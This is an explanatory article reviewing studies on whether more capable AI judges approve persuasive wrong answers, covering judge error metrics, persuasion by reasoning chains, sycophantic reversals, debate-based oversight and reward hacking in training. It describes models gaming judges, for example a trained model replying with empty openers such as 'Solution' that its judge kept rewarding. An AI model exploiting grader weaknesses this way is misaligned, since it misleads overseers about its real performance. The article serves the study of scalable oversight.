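# Does a more capable AI judge approve persuasive wrong answers more readily?

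## What it means for a judge to be persuaded by a wrong answer

An AI judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is right. The answer usually comes from another language model, the writer. Researchers also call the judge a verifier, evaluator or grader, and the writer a generator, prover or proposer. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many tasks have no answer key that a simpler program could check against. A judge may grade answers to produce a benchmark score, or supply the reward used to train a model.

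A judge with no answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and whatever the writer provides. Writers also explain, show their working and argue for their answers, which can persuade a judge to approve a wrong answer it would have rejected if shown the answer alone. A more capable judge should spot more bad arguments, but it may also follow arguments better, which could make it easier to persuade. Writers are improving too, so it is not obvious in advance whether more capable judges will approve more wrong answers or fewer.

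### How a judge gives its verdict

The simplest verdict is to accept or reject an answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the judge as a function that takes a problem and a response and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The judges in the paper write out a check of the solution before giving their verdict.

Other judges give a score. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives a single mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. Because clarity counts, a clear but wrong answer can get a middling mark even if the judge notices the error. A judge can also pick the better of two answers, but its choice may overstate how much difference it sees between them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases where the choice looks decisive although the same judge gives the two answers nearly equal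 scores when it rates them separately.

Some judges have an answer key. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models the correct answer next to the candidate answer, and accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. A judge with the key mostly has to compare the two answers, which leaves little room for an argument to sway it, so persuasion becomes a serious worry when there is no key.

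### Counting the errors

For accept-or-reject verdicts, three quantities do most of the work:

- false acceptance rate = wrong answers approved ÷ all wrong answers
- true acceptance rate = right answers approved ÷ all right answers
- persuasion effect = false acceptance rate with an argument attached − false acceptance rate for the same wrong answers without it

Many papers report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false acceptance rate.

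The words "the same wrong answers" matter in the last definition because a judge's approvals could also change if the answers changed. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), each judge graded every answer twice, once alone and once with the writer's reasoning chain, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The answer was the same both times, so a large shift in approvals must come from the chain.

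Their results also show why plain accuracy is a poor guide. Accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

accuracy = (share right × true acceptance rate) + (share wrong × (1 − false acceptance rate))

Qwen3-8B answered 94% of 500 questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, so a judge that approved everything would score 94%. When Qwen3-8B also served as the judge, its verdicts were correct 75.2% of the time when it saw only the answers and 94.6% of the time when it also saw the reasoning chains. Its accuracy rose because it stopped rejecting right answers, but it also almost stopped catching errors. These figures work out to the judge approving 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the chains and 26 with them. The sample of wrong answers is too small to give much weight to the exact persuasion effect (about 47 percentage points), but the direction is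 clear.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the two kinds of success instead, so that wrong answers count as much as right ones however few they are:

balanced accuracy = (true acceptance rate + (1 − false acceptance rate)) ÷ 2

By that measure, the GSM8K judge fell from about 68% to 57%. Collot and colleagues give an example of two judges screening 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke safety rules. The judge with 90% accuracy caught 57% of the violations, and the judge with 85% accuracy caught 76%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the judge that missed more violations. This problem doesn't arise when a judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer, because every question then contains one of each.

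The same paper works out what judge errors do to a benchmark. If a share *x* of a writer's answers is right, the judge will report a pass rate of

(true acceptance rate × *x*) + (false acceptance rate × (1 − *x*))

Differences in accuracy between writers therefore shrink in their pass rates, by a factor equal to the judge's true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate, known as Youden's J. The ranking of writers stays the same as long as the judge errs at the same rates for all of them, but persuasion breaks that condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge approves 90% of either writer's right answers, 10% of a terse writer's wrong answers and 40% of an eloquent writer's wrong answers. If the terse writer is right 60% of the time and the eloquent writer 50%, the terse writer gets a pass rate of 58% and the eloquent writer gets 65%.

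### When the verdict becomes a reward

A false acceptance on a benchmark makes the score less accurate, but in training it rewards the model being trained (the writer) for a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model marks the writer's answers, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answer the judge marks highly more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had the judge vote eight times on each answer and used the share of approvals as the reward, so six approvals gave a reward of 0.75. For open-ended tasks, the judge often works through a list of weighted criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the total weight of the criteria the judge marks as met by the total of the positive weights.

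How bad can a judge be before training on it does harm? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, answer with a simple model. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers that the writer produces to a given question. Under a common training method *p* changes over time as

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where η sets the speed of learning, σ is the spread of the rewards and J is again the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the outcome. If the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers die out. If it approves wrong ones more often, they take over. By this reckoning a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones is still a usable teacher, only a slow one.

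Experiments with random errors are also fairly reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and inverted the test results for a random share of the training batches. With 20% of batches inverted, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on clean results, though given the uncertainty, the loss could be nearly three points.

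A judge's errors are systematic. If a judge tends to approve wrong answers that sound confident, training produces a writer that sounds confident, and the false acceptance rate rises as training goes on. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward is a judge's verdict. A final test may not reveal it if the same judge grades the test. In one experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the answers during training and also graded the held-out test. Experts wrote the test's criteria, which guards against bad criteria but not against a judge that misreads answers the same way both times.

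### Two invented judges

Take 100 wrong answers and two judges, A and B, of which B is the more capable. All the numbers are invented.

| | Approved without an argument | Approved with an argument | Persuasion effect | Approved with an argument from a better writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 70 | 10 points | not measured |
| Judge B | 10 | 30 | 20 points | 55 |

When both judges are given the argument, B, the better judge, approves 30 wrong answers and the other approves 70. B is therefore the right choice for someone who has to pick a judge for this writer today.

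Adding an argument produces 20 more approvals from B, the better judge, and 10 more from A. This is partly because B had more rejections to reverse. Without the argument, B had rejected 90 answers and A only 40. As a share of those rejections, the net increase in approvals was about 22% for B and 25% for A. A large persuasion effect can therefore simply mean that the judge rejected many wrong answers before seeing an argument.

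With the new writer, judge B approves 55 wrong answers instead of 30, although B has not changed. Replacing judge A with B had cut approvals of the old writer's wrong answers from 70 to 30, so a developer who has replaced both models is still better off than at the start, but has lost 25 of the 40 points gained by switching judges. Another increase of 25 would take B to 80, leaving the developer worse off than before either replacement. B could still be the better judge even then, since nobody has tested A on the new writer's answers. The rise from 30 to 55 could come from better arguments or from mistakes that are harder to spot, and only testing B on the new writer's answers without the arguments would separate these causes.

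A paper that finds stronger judges approve fewer wrong answers doesn't necessarily contradict one that finds stronger judges are swayed more by arguments.

### What "more capable" can mean

"More capable" is also ambiguous. It can refer to size, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Plesner and colleagues trained the same writer once with a judge of 30 billion parameters and once with a judge of 4 billion. The best scores were 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller one, compared with 0.900 for training on real program tests. There was only one run with each judge, and the judges differ in more than size, so these results only hint at the effect of size.

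A "more capable" judge can mean a newer model, which may well be smaller than the one it replaces, or the same model doing more reasoning before its verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff lowered the reasoning effort of their ten judges from medium to low and found no effect on accuracy or on the balance between false acceptances and false rejections. However, their judges were given the correct answer, so they had little to reason about.

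Skill at the task itself is the sense of "capable" that bears most directly on persuasion, because a judge that can solve the problem can compare the writer's argument with its own solution. Zhou and colleagues measure this skill by having each judge solve every problem 64 times, as if it were a writer, and taking the share of correct answers. Tu and colleagues combine two senses, sorting judges into strong and weak by both size and question-answering skill.

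The capability gap is how much better the writer is than the judge at the task. It can change quickly. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was the smaller model and could solve about 67% of the math test problems alone. The writer started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The team chose a weaker judge because they expect developers to use a previous-generation model to help train the next one. If they are right, judges will usually be less capable than the writers they grade.

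A judge can also be at a disadvantage even when it is as skilled as the models arguing before it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about a short story that the arguing models could read but the judge could not. Better reasoning may not make up for that missing information.

### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one model argues to the judge for one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. An expert who had read a story was randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer to a two-choice question about it. The judge, who had not read the story, asked questions until ready to decide. The team meant this as a worst case of training on human approval, in which the expert deliberately misleads the judge half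 the time. Khan and colleagues ran consultancy with models in both roles and measured persuasiveness as how often the judge picks the answer argued for, whether or not it is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Any wrong answer it defends is then its own mistake, which is closer to how people ordinarily use a model.

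*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game in which two models argue against each other before a judge. Both models see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting. In its example, about where to go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to assess this last point, not know everything about travel. In a later variant, the second model is a critic that reads the writer's answer and tells the judge whether and why it is wrong. The 2026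 experiments by Kenton and colleagues use this variant, and the critic earns the share of the judge's votes that the writer does not win.

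## The view that more capable judges are harder to fool

Tu and colleagues started from the observation that experts are harder to mislead about their own subject than beginners are. They suspected that weak judges would trust a reasoning chain simply because it was there, while strong judges would use it as evidence. If so, persuasion becomes less of a problem as judges improve, and a developer worried about false acceptances should use a better judge.

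### Why skill should protect a judge

A judge that has worked out for itself that the answer is 17 will mostly take an eloquent case for 42 as a sign that the writer made a mistake. This protection depends on the judge's skill at the particular task, and a more capable model isn't always better at a given task. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive frontier judge solved a task about intervals in only one of three attempts, and it praised an answer with the same kind of bug as its own attempts. A cheaper judge solved the task in all three attempts and resisted the flawed answer.

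A more capable judge should also hold a firmer opinion before it reads the argument. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) told 18 models falsehoods, such as that London is the capital of France, phrased in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it denied the true claim and affirmed the false one. Larger models tended to be persuaded less often, although the trend was uneven among the Llama3 models and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Sustained persuasion may work differently from a single assertion. In the persuasive conversations of *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the average robustness score was 49.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 32.5% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The paper suggests that larger models may have had more training that makes them agreeable.

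An argument for a wrong answer usually contains an error, and a longer argument gives the judge more chances to notice it. When Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to name the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns", its reasoning put the song on the wrong album and then named the wrong woman. A judge that knows the album has a reason to distrust the answer that it wouldn't have if it saw only the name. For a judge like that, seeing the reasoning chain could even lower the false acceptance rate.

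*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested AI judges on worked solutions that contained an invented supporting fact or lacked a required step. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with invented facts and only 2.0% of the intact ones. None of the smaller judges flagged invented facts selectively. But judges of every size passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step, and the largest passed 95.3%. To notice a gap, a judge has to reconstruct the derivation, which is much harder than spotting a claim that doesn't belong. Greater capability therefore seems to help more against a writer who states something false than against one who leaves out a required step.

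### The same answers with and without the reasoning

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Tu and colleagues, who compared judges' verdicts with and without the writer's reasoning chain. They classed three of their ten judges, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as strong. The contrast was clearest on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 questions correctly, leaving 384 wrong answers for the judges to catch.

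Tu and colleagues report "overconfidence", the number of wrong answers a judge approved divided by the number of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong answers instead gives the false acceptance rate. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and the chains visible, 76.8% of all answers were wrong and 65.8% were both wrong and approved, so the false acceptance rate was about 86%. The table gives the converted figures for seven of the ten judges.

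| Judge | Wrong answers approved, answer only | Wrong answers approved, with chain | Right answers approved, answer only | Right answers approved, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama3-70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
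| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

All seven judges that Tu and colleagues classed as weak approved more wrong answers after seeing the chains, and none of the three strong judges did. The persuasion effect was about +36 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and −21 for Claude. Qwen3-8B switched from correctly rejecting an answer to wrongly approving it in 34% of the 500 cases, and Claude did so in 0.6%.

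Part of Claude's improvement comes from rejecting more answers of every kind. It rejected about 9% of the right answers when it saw them alone and 44% when it also saw the reasoning. A judge that becomes stricter in this way will approve fewer wrong answers even if it finds no errors. Balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74% for Claude and from 79% to 77% for GPT-4o, and rose from 73% to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These strong judges avoided the collapse of Qwen3-8B, whose balanced accuracy dropped from 67% to 55%. Claude's plain accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so being stricter raised its score.

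The same thing happened on HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts. With the chains, GPT-4o approved 16% of the wrong answers, down from 21%, but rejected 38% of the right ones, up from 21%. DeepSeek-V3.1 approved 7% of the wrong answers, down from 16%, but rejected 68% of the right ones, up from 38%.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Tu and colleagues told the judges to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and counted "uncertain" as a rejection. A judge that thought an answer was probably right but doubted the reasoning would have rejected it.

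A more serious limit is that Tu and colleagues, to save computing costs, didn't let the judges reason before giving a verdict, so a judge had little chance to solve the problem for itself. This matters most in mathematics. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition-level problems, Claude approved 49 of the wrong answers without the chains and 38 with them. DeepSeek-V3.1 approved 58 without them and 61 with them, and GPT-4o approved one and six. All three judges were labelled "strong", yet they ranged from rejecting nearly all the wrong answers to approving most of them, so skill at factual questions was a poor guide here. Judges that reason before answering might well do better, and all three models are now old.

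The size of the effect is also uncertain. Tu and colleagues used another sample from Natural Questions to test whether models favour their own reasoning. Qwen3-8B approved almost the same share of its own wrong answers whether it judged them straight after answering or as a separate judge that could see the chain. But showing the chain to the separate judge raised its false acceptance rate only from 42% to 49% in this sample, compared with 50% to 86% in the main experiment.

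### What the strong judges were reacting to

Tu and colleagues tested whether the strong judges found the errors or just rejected answers because of how the reasoning looked. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning chains, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers again came from Qwen3-8B, and 44.8% of them were right.

With the statements at the start of the chain, DeepSeek-V3.1's approvals fell from 24.4% of all answers to 1.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. Llama3-8B approved nearly every answer with or without the statements. Putting the same statements at the end of the chain reduced approvals less for most judges. GPT-4o still approved 39.2% of answers and Qwen3-8B 86.0%.

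Tu and colleagues then made the statements false one after another, so that a year lasted 100 days and an adult had 100 bones. Approvals mostly fell further, but GPT-4o's approval rate rose from 7.8% in the version with three changes to 23.4% in the last one.

These are shares of all answers, so they don't directly show how many right answers the judges rejected, but they do give a lower bound for DeepSeek-V3.1. If the sample again had 500 answers, 224 were right and the judge approved only five in total, so it rejected at least 219 right answers. The same calculation gives at least 102 before the tampering. The answers were the same and the added facts were true, so a judge that used the chain only as evidence about the answer would have ignored those facts. DeepSeek-V3.1 seems to have graded the chain itself and failed the answer when the chain looked odd.

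If that is right, a strong judge's protection should weaken when the writer produces wrong answers with tidy reasoning. Tu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.1 write the answers and the chains. It got 46.4% of the Natural Questions sample right, and its chains raised the share of answers approved by every judge tested, on these questions and on grade-school maths. The false acceptance rates on Natural Questions were:

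| Judge | Answer only | With DeepSeek-V3.1's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% |

Claude was still the best judge in the group, but it now approved most of the wrong answers. Its persuasion effect was about 51 points, compared with 36 for Qwen3-8B with the weaker writer. Question difficulty can't fully explain this, because Claude had rejected 88% of these wrong answers when it saw them alone. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it leads to a wrong answer. The capable judge's advantage in the main experiment therefore depended partly on the writer being weak.

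### Legal judges with an advocate on each side

Tu and colleagues gave their judges only the writer's side. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave AI judges arguments from both sides of a legal dispute and measured how much the verdict depended on which model had written them. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both parties in every case.

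Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judge set-ups, which included large and small models with more or less reasoning. A judge read the facts, the legal question and two opposing arguments by different advocates, then named the winner. Chance decided which advocate argued for which party. A judge that ignored the arguments would therefore let each advocate win about half the time. For a pair of advocates, persuadability is

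|*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and *n* is the number of trials between them. A score of 0 means an even split, 0.25 means that one advocate won three quarters of the cases, and 0.5 means that it won them all. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. With the most unequal pair of advocates and the most persuadable judge, the stronger one won about 90%.

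Among the closed models, the larger judge was usually the less persuadable one. At the higher reasoning settings, and with advocates who hadn't seen the arguments from the real case, the scores were:

| Larger judge | Score | Smaller judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.103 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.110 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.201 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.108 | GPT-5 nano | 0.135 |

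Some results did not fit this pattern. Qwen3-8B scored 0.118 with reasoning on, against 0.195 for the larger Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score of all 20 set-ups, 0.089. More reasoning generally made the large closed models less persuadable, but several smaller ones became more persuadable. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.125 to 0.170 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.145 to 0.201. Most of these differences between reasoning settings were not statistically significant.

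Suttle and Lillis offer a good explanation for some of the exceptions. A judge has to recognise the stronger argument to favour the stronger advocate. A judge that can't do this will pick almost at random and get a low persuadability score, just like a judge with firm views. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

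They also ran a one-sided test, which is closer to Tu and colleagues' experiment. Each judge first decided the case from the facts alone. It then judged the case afresh with an argument by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, for the party it had ruled against. The large closed models changed their verdicts in 7% to 19% of trials. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, which had appeared resistant to persuasion, changed its verdict in 82%.

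The Qwen results are harder to reconcile with this view. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in 72% to 81% of the one-sided trials, depending on the reasoning setting, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so in 81% to 93%. DeepSeek's large open models changed theirs in about three quarters of the trials. Size alone doesn't seem to explain why the large closed models changed their verdicts less often.

Their resistance could also depend on how the argument was presented. In another version of the one-sided test, the judge saw its own earlier verdict followed by a user's message arguing the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in 55–66% of trials, up from 11–18%, while GPT-5.1 reversed itself slightly less often than before. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's reversals to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A developer who lets the writer reply to the judge's objections might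 get a much weaker judge than a single-pass test suggests.

None of this shows how often the judges were fooled, because the cases had no scored right answer. Some persuasion is also desirable in a court. Suttle and Lillis had copies of the same advocate argue against each other, after giving one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won between 51% and 68% of the verdicts in each of the eight match-ups, so the judges were responding at least partly to better legal points.

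### Larger and smaller judges from one family

Claude and Qwen differ in much more than capability. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares judges within one family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It measures bias, which is related to persuasion but simpler. Each test item has a better and a worse response. The researchers alter the item to give the judge an irrelevant reason to prefer the worse response, such as a confident tone, a citation or attractive formatting, and count how many of the judge's originally correct choices flip.

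Among judges that write out their verdicts, larger ones flipped noticeably less often. Judges that only output a score rarely flipped at any size. Larger judges of both kinds were also more accurate, with and without the misleading features.

But Zhou, Huang and colleagues had trained all these judges to resist the same 12 biases that the test measures. GPT-4o wrote plausible responses with subtle errors and the misleading feature, and the training rewarded judges for preferring the better response. The experiment therefore shows how size matters in judges with this training, which most judges don't have.

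Training with biased examples reduced the share of correct choices that the 7-billion-parameter judge flipped from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without those examples reduced it only to 20.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model without this special training, flipped 10.2%, and the older GPT-3.5 flipped 35.2%. Capability and targeted training both seem to help, and a small judge with the right training can match a much stronger one on the biases it trained against. General accuracy is a weaker predictor of how often a judge flips. Two scoring judges built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model were both right about 83% of the time on unaltered pairs, but one flipped 11.4% of its correct choices and the other 23.3%.

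*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar link between accuracy and bias in untrained judges. Qwen3-1.7B reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the stronger MiniMax models reversed 12% to 15%. The correlation across eight judges was very strong (−0.96), though it comes from a single dataset.

For explanations, as opposed to superficial features, the best comparison within families comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Their judges read images as well as text, and graded answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 of which were wrong, and a short justification for each. The judges could see the image, so they had the evidence in front of them. These are the false acceptance rates for the open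 models:

| Judge | Answer only | With explanation | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33% | 73% | 40 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59% | 82% | 23 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56% | 74% | 18 points |
| Gemma 3-4B | 45% | 62% | 17 points |
| Gemma 3-12B | 53% | 78% | 25 points |
| Gemma 3-27B | 59% | 70% | 10 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58% | 90% | 31 points |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 67% | 72% | 5 points |

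In every family, the largest judge had the smallest persuasion effect. That supports the view, but only the larger InternVL judge also approved fewer wrong answers than the smallest judge in its family once it saw the explanations. The smallest Qwen judge started with more rejections that explanations could reverse, but those rejections didn't reflect much insight, since without explanations it also rejected 61% of the right answers.

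The closed models were generally harder to sway, and two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, approved fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's false acceptance rate fell from 38% to 32%. GPT-5.6 Luna was the worst of the six at answering the questions itself. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at answering them, with 74% correct, but its false acceptance rate rose from 59% to 67% when it saw an explanation.

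## The view that capability does not protect a judge and can add a weakness

Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly all of a weak writer's wrong answers but approved most of those by DeepSeek-V3.1. A more capable judge might have caught more of DeepSeek's. A more pessimistic view is that capability does not reliably protect a judge and can even add a weakness, because a capable judge can find reasons for a wrong answer that would never occur to a weaker one.

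### How skill could mislead

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, argues that accepting a wrong answer for a reason takes some ability, because the model has to construct a plausible line of reasoning from the problem to that answer. Suppose a train ticket costs £10, children pay half, and a writer says that two adults and three children pay £30. The right answer is £35. A judge that muddles the arithmetic may get £25 or £45 and see no connection with £30. A more capable judge may notice that £30 would be right if one child travelled free, remember that railways make such offers, and conclude that one was meant to apply here.

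Training may add to the problem, because developers train reasoning models to work at length from the material in the prompt. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) suspect that this makes a model more likely to rationalise the material than to question it. Such a judge would build on a false premise in the writer's answer, and more thinking time would only make its defence of the premise more elaborate.

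Weak judges are still unsafe, because a judge can also approve an answer for no reason, as the weak judges in Tu and colleagues' study seemed to do when they saw a reasoning chain. A more capable judge should make this mistake less often. Whether it approves fewer wrong answers overall depends on whether its reasoning leads it to approve enough additional wrong answers to cancel that gain.

### A wrong hint on hard arithmetic

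Chang tested the idea on the 100 longest problems in GSM8K, adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 never gave the hinted answer, and GPT-5.1 gave it eight times. If both models were equally easy to mislead, a gap this large would turn up less than 1% of the time.

GPT-3.5 was still much worse at the problems, solving 43% of them compared with GPT-5.1's 76%. None of GPT-3.5's 57 errors matched the hint, while a third of GPT-5.1's 24 errors did. GPT-5.1 is the better choice for getting right answers. But whoever writes the hint chooses which wrong answer to suggest, so during training a writer could exploit the few GPT-5.1 errors it can steer more easily than GPT-3.5's many errors, which it can't steer.

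Chang thinks GPT-3.5 couldn't rationalise the hint on problems this hard. GPT-3.5's results on 500 easier problems fit this explanation. When a second model checked its reasoning and could ask for another attempt, GPT-3.5 still adopted the wrong hint in 24% to 32% of cases on the easier problems, depending on the checker, but never did on the hard ones.

The results on the easier problems also limit the claim, because the hint misled the more capable models less often. Without a checker, it misled GPT-3.5 in 68% of cases and GPT-4o in 44%. With a checker, it misled GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in at most 1.2% of cases. Capability raised the risk only on the hard problems, where GPT-3.5 often failed anyway.

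The counts also don't show that GPT-5.1 rationalised the hinted answers. GPT-3.5 might have lost track of the hint in a long problem. Chang also describes a different failure, in which a model's reasoning disputes the hint but its final answer adopts it, so the model hasn't rationalised the hint. When GPT-5.1 worked with a checker on the hard problems, it still gave the hinted answer in three or four cases out of 100, and Chang attributes these to mismatches of this kind that the checker missed. The test also asked the models to solve problems, not to grade someone else's answers.

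In another of Chang's tests, the models did act as judges, deciding whether the causal reasoning in 304 short cases was valid or flawed. They were then told that their answer might be wrong and asked to think again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct verdicts, GPT-4-Turbo 38%, GPT-3.5 21% and GPT-5.2 13%. Claude and GPT-4-Turbo had been right at least 96% of the time at first, and GPT-3.5 only 62%. High accuracy didn't ensure that a judge kept its correct verdicts, although the newest model abandoned the smallest share. The challenge contained no argument, however, so the judges needed no skill to follow it.

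Chang gives more prominence to a test on claims about what would have happened if something had been different, but the result is weak evidence. GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, so it didn't approve all the claims it failed to reject. The 20% and 92% figures are also hard to reconcile, because Chang's confidence intervals imply that both are out of 100 cases, and 20 rejections plus 92 conditional verdicts make 112.

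### Doctored legal documents

Molfetta and colleagues tested how far models defer to documents. They used an AI model to write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how acts of European Union law affect one another, for example when one repeals another. Seven models answered the questions without documents, with the genuine documents, and with doctored ones. The doctored documents had altered dates, exceptions or relations between provisions, so that a model reasoning from them would reach a wrong option that the text never stated outright. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material.

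Two indices summarise the results:

- Parametric Override Index = 1 − (accuracy without documents − accuracy with doctored documents) ÷ (1 − accuracy with doctored documents)
- Citation Sycophancy Index = 1 − (accuracy with genuine documents − accuracy with doctored documents) ÷ (1 − accuracy with doctored documents)

A lower value on either index is meant to indicate more deference to the doctored text. The override index simplifies to the error rate without documents divided by the error rate with doctored documents. The sycophancy index simplifies to the error rate with genuine documents divided by the error rate with doctored documents. The table gives the accuracies and resulting indices for five of the models, all in per cent.

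| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Doctored documents | Override index | Sycophancy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 78 | 47 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 68 | 25 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 63 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 43 | 9 |

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist misleading authority less. They mainly compare Llama-3.1 with the GPT-OSS models, which differ in much more than size. Meta and OpenAI trained them on different data, and only OpenAI trained its models to reason at length. Any of these differences could explain the gap in resistance.

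Comparisons within a model family only weakly support the conclusion. With doctored documents, the two GPT-OSS models' scores differed by 0.3 percentage points, or about three questions. The larger model has lower indices almost entirely because it did better without documents and with genuine ones. The larger Qwen-3 model did better than the smaller one in all three conditions, yet its indices make it look more deferential.

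Llama-3.1 may seem resistant partly because it makes little use of the documents it is given. Even with the genuine documents, it got only 68% of the questions right. A model like this is helped less by true documents and misled less by false ones. Similarly, the small legal judges seemed hard to persuade because they couldn't tell good arguments from bad.

Deferring to the text was also fairly sensible in this test, because the questions were meant to be hard to answer without the documents and a doctored date looks like any other date. In a parallel test on medical questions, where the models already knew more, GPT-OSS 120B got 54.8% right with doctored passages and Llama-3.1 got 11.9%. If training to reason made models rationalise whatever they read, it should have hurt the GPT-OSS models there too.

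### Responses with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often approve responses that contain no answer. The researchers noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and began replying with openers such as "Solution", which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept approving. They then tested a range of judges on questions from five datasets, using ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". The judges also had the correct answer, so they only had to check whether the response contained it.

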